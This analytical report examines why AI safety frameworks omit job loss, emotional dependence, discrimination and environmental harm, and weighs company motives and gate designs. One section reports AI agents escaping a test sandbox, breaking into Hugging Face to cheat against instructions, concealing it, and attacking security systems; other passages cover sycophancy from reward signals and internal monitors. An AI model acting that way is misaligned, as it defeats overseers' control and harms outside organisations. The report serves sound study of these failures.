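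| Severe | Possibly, if AI explains much of the shortfall in jobs | Possibly for the whole industry, but not for one model |
| Net new | Partly, since automation is old but AI can do office work that earlier software couldn't | No |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Mostly not, on present evidence | Partly, since carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and deaths are permanent |

Job loss could reach OpenAI's severity bar, which includes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If AI caused the entire shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs, each job would have paid $80,000, and nobody found other work, the lost wages would come to $120 billion a year and pass $200 billion within two years. All three assumptions are too pessimistic, and the calculation leaves out any economic gains from AI. But the result is close enough to the bar that OpenAI would need to do its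 own estimate before dismissing job loss as too small.

Whether anyone can remedy job loss depends on how far it goes. Most people who miss out on one job find another, though a bad start can hold back a career for years. Kulveit and colleagues warn of a permanent loss of human influence, but nothing in the payroll records resembles that yet.

The environmental cost of data centres depends heavily on how much damage a tonne of carbon dioxide does. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that a tonne does about $190 of damage. At that price, the emissions of all the world's data centres cause about $34 billion of damage a year. EconoTimes notes that a 2026 paper by the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig implies a cost of more than $1,200 a tonne, which would raise the total to at least $216 billion. Han, Wu and colleagues estimated in *The Unpaid Toll* (2024) that air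 pollution from American data centres could also contribute to about 1,300 early deaths a year by 2030.

The figures for a single model are far smaller. Even at $1,200 a tonne, the emissions from training the largest Llama 3.1 model caused about $11 million of damage. A model that hundreds of millions of people use would cause more over its lifetime, but the total would have to be thousands of times the training figure to reach OpenAI's threshold.

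A developer can attribute part of its environmental impact to a single model, because it knows how long its chips ran and roughly how much power they drew. It could therefore state the electricity used in training and for a typical task. It couldn't attribute data centre construction in the same way, because companies plan data centres years ahead for models that don't exist yet, and many models and other services share the same machines. A condition on one model's release would apply only after the company had built the data centre and used the energy for training.

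Researchers can't attribute job losses to a single model with current evidence. Payroll studies measure an occupation's exposure to AI in general, and can't distinguish the effect of ChatGPT from that of Claude or Gemini. Employers often use several models and switch between them. If OpenAI had withheld one of its models, many employers would have bought a similar one from a competitor. This is a principled reason not to make a release depend on a forecast of job losses, but not a reason to leave job loss out of OpenAI's Research Categories.

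### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

Records of emotional dependence, by contrast, come from a single company's product, so it is clear which chatbot people were using, but only that company can see the records. In October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress. The last column converts these estimates into numbers of people, as an illustration, for a chatbot with a billion weekly users.

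| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages | People, at a billion weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts | 1.5 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

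ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published the shares. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted them into about 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Some users show more than one kind of sign, so adding the three figures would count those users more than once.

The estimates are also very uncertain. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a detector wrongly flagged one in every thousand unaffected users, it would produce about a million false alarms among a billion users, equal to two-thirds of the 1.5 million people in the first row. But a detector also misses people who are in distress and don't mention it to a chatbot. OpenAI warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve.

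A weekly share also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same 1.5 million people showed signs of attachment every week, the problem would be persistent but limited to them. If the people changed from week to week, many more would be affected, most of them briefly.

Even accurate figures wouldn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. In the US government's annual survey on drug use and health, about 5% of adults report that they seriously considered suicide in the past year. Any product with a billion users will have many such people among them, and some will talk to a chatbot because they are already in crisis. The randomised trials so far have been too small and short to show whether chatbots cause rare, serious harms.

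Emotional attachment is a partial exception because, unlike becoming suicidal, becoming attached to ChatGPT requires using it. The chatbot must therefore be part of the cause of the attachment, though not necessarily of any harm that follows. Some people may be attached to it and better off, for example because it helps them through a bereavement.

Given these figures, OpenAI can't rule out severe harm on the grounds that too few people would be affected. If the chatbot led to grave injury for 1 in 500 of the 1.5 million people in the last row, that would be 3,000 people, which is above the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The true proportion could be far lower, and no published data show what happened to these users afterwards.

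OpenAI is much better placed than outsiders to find out whether its model's behaviour contributes to signs of attachment in users. It estimated that its October 2025 update reduced undesirable responses in real conversations by 65% for mental health and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. Those figures measure the model's responses, not how users fared. If signs of attachment became rarer soon after the update, but not among people still using an older model, that would be evidence that the model's behaviour had been contributing to them.

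## What incidents, lawsuits and company decisions show about motives

Companies don't publish their discussions about what a safety framework will cover. Anyone judging their motives has to infer them from the companies' actions, and should decide beforehand what would count as evidence.

If companies leave harms out for convenience, we would expect the omitted harms to be tied to their main sources of revenue, and safety frameworks to loosen as competition grows. Three of the four omitted harms fit the first prediction, because emotional dependence, job loss and energy use all tend to grow as people use AI more. If the narrow focus is principled, we would expect companies to accept real losses to control the harms they track and to fund serious work on the others.

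Discrimination doesn't fit the commercial explanation. Few employers would pay extra for a biased model, and a developer that corrected the bias would lose little business. Cyberattacks don't fit it either. OpenAI and Google both track their models' hacking skills, even though these are close to the programming skills that customers pay for.

The evidence fits the prediction about competition better. Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind, while its current policy presents the most ambitious measures as recommendations for the whole industry. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and judges that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk. These changes show that competition affects what a company promises, but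 they weaken rules for dangers the companies already track and don't explain why job loss was never among those dangers.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the problem. In a longer account published a few days later, OpenAI was unusually frank about how it had weighed users' approval against its own testers' doubts.

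Late in training, a model answers many prompts, and the training process rewards answers that score well on measures such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. For this update, OpenAI added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this measure and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

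The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a small trial with users, which drew on measures such as ratings and usage patterns. Some expert testers had doubts, mostly about the model's tone and style. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI later said that releasing the update was "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user data over the testers.

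This is fair evidence for the commercial explanation. OpenAI treated users' approval as a sign that the model was good for them, and a company that depends on people coming back can easily confuse the two. But the testers' doubts were vague and the automated tests contradicted them, so a company with no interest in engagement might have made the same decision. The lack of a test for sycophancy is harder to excuse, since OpenAI already knew about the risk.

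OpenAI then acted fast. On Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. This counts only slightly in its favour, because the earlier version was ready to use and users were already complaining. Holding back a popular new model because of its effect on lonely users would have been a better test of principle, and OpenAI has not reported doing that.

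### Lawsuits over chatbot harm

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide that April. They allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI had weakened its rules for such conversations to keep users engaged. OpenAI denies that it caused his death, and says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards. He died about two weeks before the April update to GPT-4o that OpenAI later withdrew, so that update can't have been responsible. The case concerns the design of GPT-4o more generally.

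Other families brought similar claims, and in January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the courts to handle them together. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to users' psychological decline. More suits followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) reports one from a mother whose daughter had confided in ChatGPT on the night of her suicide.

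State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. The eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also allege a commercial motive, citing some OpenAI models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency.

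These are allegations, and the number of suits adds less support than it might seem to, because the eight states share the same lawyers and their complaints contain large identical passages. They are closer to one investigation than to eight. The court rulings have been about procedure and don't settle whether ChatGPT caused a death. The January order coordinates the cases. In April a federal judge let a suit continue on behalf of the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI had argued that the court should dismiss it because his family had also sued in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

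The families were still pursuing their cases in San Francisco on 1 December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) described one case. Charbel Habib, from Lebanon, is suing over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. He believes that conversations with ChatGPT convinced Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer.

Even a verdict against OpenAI might reveal little about its motives, because a company can make a defective product through an honest mistake. Internal documents disclosed in the cases could be more useful. If they showed that staff had proposed a limit on emotional reliance and executives had rejected it to protect engagement, that would be the best evidence yet that the company left this harm out for convenience. Neglect would be a better explanation if the documents showed that nobody had raised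 the subject.

The states also don't divide harms the way safety frameworks do. Besides suicide and delusions, their complaints cover AI agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests such agents.

### Tests of ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and features that it turns on for users it believes are aged 13 to 17. The company promised that the chatbot would not encourage emotional dependence. The advocacy group Common Sense Media had been testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts since July and repeated the tests after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), from the group's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

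The institute's mental health tests used 390 different prompts. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that the response to 201 of them should direct the user to sources of help. The table shows how often ChatGPT did so on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| What the reply included | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
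| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute wanted at least 95% of these replies to include a hotline, professional or medical resource. For prompts about suicide and self-harm, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. However, ChatGPT generally refused to provide methods of self-harm or to take part in sexual roleplay. The institute's experts also judged much of its advice clinically sound.

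The results on emotional dependence are more relevant to motives. When a tester told ChatGPT that friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied, both before and after the launch, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult if the danger came from another person, such as a stranger online, but rarely did so if the problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT. The commercial explanation predicts this pattern, because the safeguard was weakest where a strong one would most reduce use.

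Other changes don't fit the explanation that OpenAI was trying to keep teenagers talking. After the launch, ChatGPT's messages were about half as long, and only 2% of its replies to the crisis prompts ended with a question, down from 28%, although many still closed with an offer of more help.

OpenAI disputes the findings, especially those on alerts to parents. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts, and no parent received an alert. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that much of this testing took place before the parents' and teenagers' accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The institute checked and found that some accounts had been linked for less than the three hours OpenAI specified and others for more, so the objection weakens the result but does not refute it. OpenAI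 also said its own larger dataset showed an increase in hotline information for users under 18.

The study has other limits. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds of tests, so the teen settings may not have caused the differences. The institute also didn't calculate how often its reviewers agreed. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. That funding would be more likely to make it lenient than harsh.

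A poor score from outside testers doesn't prove that OpenAI cares less about excluded harms, because it also released GPT-5.6 Sol despite the model's weak score on SecureBio's high-risk biology prompts. Its decision to launch the product before adding alerts about eating disorders is more revealing. OpenAI announced the alerts on 18 August but didn't introduce them until 10 September, and no published rule required it to delay the launch until they were in place.

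### The Astra pause and the break-ins

The best evidence for a principled motive comes from the same summer. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get data that would help them cheat. They had explicit instructions not to use the web, and they tried to hide what they had done.

Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models entered real organisations' systems during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and the models discounted evidence that their targets were real.

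After these break-ins, it is hard to dismiss cyberattacks and loss of control as inventions that distract from real problems. But the break-ins did far less damage than any framework's severity threshold, so we can't infer from them how severe the danger could become.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could safely resume. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a different model, had reached the Critical threshold (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It suspended any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. According to Fortune (2026), the two-week training pause that OpenAI disclosed on 18 August was its first pause in any AI development over safety concerns.

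OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates a 20% computing overhead, but only on the activity it monitors, so the overhead is less than a fifth of the company's total computing. It is still a large expense, and OpenAI has reportedly said it will not pass the cost directly to customers.

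The delay was short, though. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company restarted its largest training run on 28 August, rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later. The release came less than four weeks after the first warning.

The short delay may have been enough. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%, in tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks. In another test, the company gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

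OpenAI's framework required it to halt development at the Critical level until it had adequate safeguards, but self-interest could also explain much of the response. A model that breaks into other companies exposes its developer to lawsuits and lost customers, and could attack the developer's own systems.

OpenAI had early warnings of both harms. Before the Hugging Face break-in, one of its teams had noticed an agent from the same experiment using the internet in May, and its testers had sensed a problem with GPT-4o. In both cases OpenAI missed the significance of the warning and acted quickly once people outside the company were affected. It gave up far more over the cyberattack. We would expect this if the company were focusing on severe harm as a matter of principle, but also if it found it easier to slow its research than to make its chatbot less appealing.

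### Staff and spending

How a company organises its safety staff could also reveal its priorities, but the best-known example from 2026 is disputed. The *Financial Times* reported in August that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and argued that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety.

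Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. This could mean less attention to catastrophic risks, or it could put the work closer to the people who build the models. If OpenAI did cut back, it reduced its work on the dangers it tracks, which would count against the claim that it neglects other harms to concentrate on these.

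Developers fund some work on harms their safety frameworks exclude, such as OpenAI's mental health benchmark and Anthropic's research on societal impacts. The Youth AI Safety Institute also credits OpenAI with publishing more about its teen product than many companies do. But developers don't publish comparable budgets for the harms they track and the harms they exclude, so we can't tell whether they take the excluded harms seriously or spend just enough to have some work to cite.

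### Whose harm counts

Some critics think the question of motive is too narrow. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, argue that risk results from human choices about what to name, measure and address, though people treat it as an objective property of AI models. Companies write lists of risks partly to set priorities and satisfy regulators, and these lists influence which harms everyone else considers important. Technical terms such as "mitigations" direct attention to what engineers can fix and away from people's rights and who owes them compensation.

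News coverage of the Hugging Face break-in described a "rogue" agent, and an independent investigation treated OpenAI's governance as outside its scope, even though it found that several human decisions had contributed. If people see the danger as something inside the model, they will leave it to the companies and their technical experts, and ask fewer questions about who was responsible.

Domino and Weedon are right that every list of harms involves a choice, and OpenAI's removal of persuasion shows how much freedom companies have in making it. But a list based on human rights would involve choices too, so we can't use their argument to decide which harms belong in a framework. It is a good reason for companies to explain their choices and for other people to have a say in them. It is also a reason to be careful about adding harms to company frameworks, because doing so would give companies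 more authority to decide what counts as discrimination or an unhealthy attachment.

Some on the American left go further and call warnings about catastrophe "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates AI's power and so helps the companies selling it. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, an article for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, Phillips (2026) replies that the technology poses real dangers that the left should not ignore. The article begins with the Hugging Face break-in and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligent AI. Phillips looks to organised labour and state regulation to confront these dangers.

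A week later, Jacobin also published a different view, Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), which argues that there is no need to wait for a future catastrophe because AI is already doing serious damage. It says exaggerated claims about AI have encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready. The two articles are compatible, since a company can exaggerate how well its model gives medical advice and still have a model that can break into another company's network. Phillips is more convincing about hype, because a danger can be real even if talking about it is good for business.

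### Sincere and convenient at once

A safety framework can end up serving a company's commercial interests even when everyone involved acts in good faith. Suppose a company's safety staff propose two new requirements for releasing a chatbot. One would make it refuse some questions about viruses, which few customers ask. The other would make it end long conversations with isolated users. The staff believe in both proposals, and the executives think they are judging each on its merits. But because the second would cost the company more, it will face more questions about whether the evidence is good enough, whether users would resent it and whether a regulator should decide instead. Many of these questions will be reasonable. After several years of such meetings, the company's list of dangers will omit the ones that are most expensive to control, even though every danger on it belongs there.

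One sign of this would be requiring stronger evidence for harms that are costly to control. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology without definitive evidence. It has not taken similar precautions over emotional dependence, despite signs of attachment in a small share of its very large user base. A pandemic would be much worse than most cases of dependence, which justifies some of the difference, but probably doesn't justify also leaving emotional dependence off the research list.

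A company's motive for leaving out a harm also doesn't settle whether its framework should cover that harm. OpenAI could have a selfish reason for leaving out job loss and still be right that a release gate wouldn't prevent it. Another company could leave out emotional dependence in good faith and be wrong to do so.

Motives matter more when a company asks people to believe something they can't check. OpenAI's claim that more teenagers now see hotline information rests on unpublished data. Its evidence that Astra was safe to release comes largely from its own tests. If commercial pressure affects how the company interprets ambiguous results, as it may have with GPT-4o, outsiders have reason to ask for the data in both cases.

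## How a wider framework could work

A company that wants to take the excluded harms more seriously has four main options. It could add them to its existing thresholds. It could put them on a second track, with a lower severity threshold and lighter duties. It could keep its list short but publish a reason for every exclusion and search for new risks. Or it could leave its release gates unchanged and rely on monitoring, public policy and duties on business users. A company could combine these options, but they put different people in charge and fail in different ways.

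| Design | Who decides | What triggers action | Main cost | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add harms to existing thresholds | The company's leadership and safety advisers | A model reaches a capability threshold | Delayed releases and more work for senior safety staff | Thresholds so high that no model reaches them |
| Second track | A separate company team, preferably using outsiders' definitions | A model does worse than a published limit | New tests and some slower or narrower releases | Easy tests and generous limits |
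| Reasons for exclusions and a search for new risks | The company, with outsiders judging its reasons | New evidence, such as a cluster of incidents | A modest amount of staff time | Stock phrases that nobody revises |
| Monitoring, duties on business users and public policy | Regulators, courts and legislators | Evidence of harm after release | Compliance and lawsuits, including for companies that only use AI | Action that comes too late |

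### Adding harms to the existing thresholds

Adding a harm to the existing thresholds would give the most protection against it. The developer would have a release gate for that harm and, under California's SB 53, a legal duty to follow it. That duty also gives companies a reason to resist. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, so a company that volunteered a threshold for a loosely defined harm would take on a risk that its competitors could avoid.

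Capability thresholds also suit these harms badly, because they concern the most a model can do, while discrimination and emotional dependence depend on how it usually behaves. According to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI already measures capabilities at the model's maximum reasoning effort, to find the upper limit, but runs its safety tests at the lowest setting, which accounts for the vast majority of use. The October 2025 update to GPT-5 nearly doubled the model's score on difficult emotional-reliance conversations by changing how it replied, but both versions would probably have fallen on the same side of a capability threshold.

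The worry about diluting scarce attention is most serious for this design, because the same people would have to judge both whether a model could help make a pathogen and whether it encourages unhealthy attachments.

### A second track

A second track could have its own staff and rules. Google's lower severity level and OpenAI's Research Categories are partial precedents, but neither covers any of the four harms. A full version would need a test, a published limit and a consequence for each harm. The consequence could be milder than withholding the model, such as blocking one use of it or releasing it more slowly.

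A team at Google DeepMind worked out much of the necessary structure before the company had a safety framework. Their 2023 paper, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al.), proposed testing AI in three layers, each covering more of the setting in which people use it. For misinformation, testers would first check how often a model gets facts wrong, then whether people believe its errors, and finally whether the errors damage public trust in shared sources of news. The team also considered who should do the testing.

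| Layer | What testers examine | Who is best placed to test | Where the excluded harms fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model, its training data and its outputs | The model's developer | Biased outputs; energy used per answer |
| Human interaction | What happens to people who use it, and whether it works equally well for them | The company that runs the application | Emotional dependence; unequal results for different users |
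| Systemic impact | Effects on society, the economy and the environment | Governments and other outside bodies | Job loss; damage from data centres |

Testers can work on all three layers at once. Most of the existing tests the team surveyed in October 2023 examined only the model. The tests also left gaps within the subjects they covered. Of 83 tests for stereotyping and similar harms, 17% dealt with links between gender and occupation, while traits such as disability, age and religion got little attention.

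More recent research suggests that companies still pay less attention to harms further from the model. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) applied the three layers to 1,901 AI incidents involving companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For 44% of incidents that arose in the model's capabilities, the company did not name that type of risk in its filings before the incident or in the next filing after it. The figure was 58% for incidents that arose in human interaction and 60% for those at the systemic layer.

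The main danger for a second track is that developers would treat it as a formality. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored how detailed reports were on subjects such as bias and environmental impact, from 0 to 3. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64. One person who worked for a developer said such tests often ran only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The researchers interviewed only ten people, but their accounts are consistent with the low scores. A company with those incentives would be tempted to set itself easy tests and lenient limits. Outside testers with their own unpublished questions would make this harder.

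### Reasons for exclusions and a search for new risks

Publishing a reason for each exclusion would fill the gap that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks, and it wouldn't delay any release. Developers could sensibly start with the EU Code's wider list of risks. To be useful, each reason should include the criterion that the harm fails to meet and the evidence that would change the company's decision. For example, OpenAI might write that it excludes emotional dependence because nobody has shown that it causes thousands of grave injuries, and that it would reconsider if a follow-up study of heavily attached users found serious harm in more than 1 in 1,000.

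Harms beyond the four discussed here would also need a reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that frameworks also give less emphasis to unlawful surveillance and to intimate images made without consent.

A company could look for new risks by reviewing incident databases, complaints and lawsuits twice a year. After releasing a sycophantic update, OpenAI planned an "alpha" phase in which users could choose to try some models early and give feedback. That could reveal problems nobody had thought to test for. But people who volunteer to try a new chatbot probably like chatbots more than most, and may be slow to complain about one that flatters them.

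American securities filings show that required disclosures can be incomplete and vague. Listed companies must describe risks that matter to investors, and can face legal liability for misleading them. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies named the relevant type of risk in their filings for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms such as disinformation and the concentration of power. When a company had named the risk in advance, it usually left the passage unchanged in its next filing or revised it only in general terms. Only 2.7% of these cases led to a revision that mentioned the product, technology or harm involved.

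These figures cover only listed companies, so they exclude OpenAI and Anthropic, and the researchers relied mainly on AI models to classify the incidents. Still, companies can evidently widen their disclosures quickly. They had failed to name the risk in 85% of incidents of stereotyping and abusive content before 2024, but in only 3% since. The study can't establish whether new laws, public attention or something else led to the change. A rule for safety frameworks would have to cover harm to people other than investors, because a rule about harm to investors lets companies leave out harms that don't cost them money.

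Somebody must also read the reasons and be able to object to them. The International AI Safety Report notes that there are no standardised external audits of safety frameworks, so for now journalists and academics would have to do this.

### Leaving release gates alone

The last design would reserve release gates for catastrophes, in line with the companies' view. One detailed version is *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*, a proposal for an American law from the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology. The law would treat the most capable models, and AI used for decisions about things such as jobs, housing and credit, as products. Developers would be liable for harm if a safer design would have been worth its cost. They would also have to warn customers about dangers discovered after release, and update or recall the product where necessary.

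Businesses that use AI, except small businesses, would also have duties. They often know little about a model's weaknesses. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had named the relevant risk in advance for 58% of incidents involving AI systems they had supplied, compared with 24% of incidents involving systems they had only used. The proposal would therefore require developers to publish a data sheet with each system's foreseeable risks and test results, like the safety sheets that come with hazardous chemicals.

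This would suit discrimination well, since a rejected applicant can sue, but someone who never got a job because of automation would have no obvious claim. The proposal also encourages box-ticking, because if a company had done the required tests and paperwork, courts would presume it had acted reasonably unless the person suing proved otherwise.

Regulators could act without waiting for a lawsuit. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine online services up to 10% of their worldwide revenue, and fines that large would give companies a financial reason to prevent harms that currently cost them little. Monitoring a harm can become an excuse for never acting on it. The World Internet Conference report suggests reassessing a routinely managed risk when use grows substantially, when AI is used in settings where mistakes matter more, or when similar incidents cluster. A framework could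 use those conditions to decide when a harm moves from monitoring to a release gate.

### A release gate for emotional dependence

Of the four harms, emotional dependence is the best suited to a release gate. The following example shows how a gate might work at a hypothetical company that has a billion weekly users and wants to replace its current model. The example's numbers are invented, except those from a named source.

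The company starts with a test of 1,000 difficult conversations, and the same judges mark both models without knowing which is which. They mark a reply down if it encourages dependence or is cold. *CompanionBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI companionship, gives its lowest score for either fault. If only dependence were penalised, the easiest way to pass would be to refuse to discuss feelings. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that an abrupt refusal can itself hurt someone who had come to feel accepted by the chatbot.

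The new model must score at least 80% and no more than 3 percentage points below the best earlier model. Comparing it only with its immediate predecessor would let five successive drops of 2 points add up to 10. The 80% floor is low because clinicians disagree about many of these replies. Suppose the current model is the best so far, with a score of 97%, and the new one scores 95.5%. The new model passes, and the company moves on to a staged release, in which a small share of users get it first.

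The company gives the new model to 2 million randomly chosen users and compares them with 2 million who keep the old one. After several weeks, an automated detector looks for signs of unhealthy attachment. Suppose that 0.15% of users of the old model really show such signs, which is OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT in a given week. The detector finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

In the group using the old model, 3,000 people show signs of attachment. The detector flags 2,400 of them and about 2,000 others, so 45% of the 4,400 flags are false alarms. If the new model makes attachment 10% more common, the detector flags about 4,640 people in the group using it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Among a billion users, a 10% increase would mean 150,000 more people showing signs of attachment each week.

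False alarms affect both groups almost equally, so they don't make the new model look worse than it is, but they do make a small effect harder to detect. The table gives the number of users the company needs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real increase, if it accepts a 5% chance of reporting an increase when nothing has changed.

| Real increase in attachment | Users per group, with a perfect detector | Users per group, with the detector in the example |
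|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| 50% | 41,000 | 86,000 |
| 10% | 860,000 | 1.9 million |

A company with a billion users can therefore detect a 10% increase in attachment by testing the new model on about 0.2% of them. A company with a million users has too few to detect that increase, though it would notice if attachment doubled. Weidinger and colleagues warn that tests may miss harms with small effects and poorly understood causes, and attachment to chatbots may well be one of them.

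Another problem is that each added measure raises the chance of a false alarm. If the company checked 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 64% chance that at least one wrongly counted against a harmless model. Repeating any alarming result with a fresh group of users would cut that to about 5%. But it would reduce the chance of confirming a real problem from 80% to 64%, and the model would stay in use for longer. The company should choose one main measure in advance and keep the others as background information.

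Under the withdrawal rule, if a second group confirms the increase, the company restores the old model for everyone within a day. OpenAI managed to restore an old model that quickly in April 2025. Someone outside the product team makes the decision, and the company publishes the figures. If the result is unclear, the company could take a milder step, such as having the chatbot notify users when a conversation has moved from practical help to emotional support, as *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) proposes.

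OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every ten weeks, so an eight-week trial before each would take up most of the time between them. As a compromise, a developer could widen the release after two weeks if attachment hasn't risen sharply, and keep a few million people on the old model for longer as a comparison. This would catch a large effect early and a gradual one later, but it would expose more people to the gradual one than a full eight-week trial would.

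The gate could still fail, because signs of attachment are not the same as harm, and a company could train its model to steer users away from the phrases its detector looks for. The company should therefore also ask a random sample of both groups how they feel and how much time they spend with other people, and let outside researchers analyse the answers.

One fair objection is that such a gate lets a company decide which attachments are healthy, when an adult may have good reasons to confide mainly in a chatbot. But the company already influences these relationships whenever it updates a model, and the gate would restrict what the company releases, not what users do. Clinicians and users from outside the company could define the warning signs, and a regulator could eventually set the limit.

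### Discrimination

Discrimination is much easier to test, because paired tests don't expose users to the model. In the hiring study by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo treated the two candidates differently in about 6% of pairs. At that rate, roughly 4,600 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-percentage-point gap in either direction.

The gate should apply to each use of a model separately. A developer could test realistic prompts for hiring, lending and medical advice, and compare the gaps with those of its previous model. If the new model exceeded the limit for hiring, the developer could still release it for other uses, but forbid customers to rank applicants with it until the problem was corrected. Employers would still need to test their own prompts and job adverts.

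Developers probably won't do this consistently unless somebody requires it. Reuel and colleagues found that reporting on bias had become less frequent and less detailed over successive releases. Someone at one for-profit developer told them that, in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay". Lawmakers should also choose what counts as unfair treatment, because a company left to choose could pick a definition its model already meets.

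### Environmental costs

An AI developer could publish a yearly ceiling on the whole company's electricity use and emissions, including those from computing it rents from others, and postpone new training runs if it was about to exceed the ceiling. A limit on the electricity each model uses per answer would miss most of the environmental harm, because total consumption can rise even as models become more efficient. Local officials would still set limits on air pollution and water at each site. A growing company can raise a voluntary ceiling, so a binding one would have to come from government.

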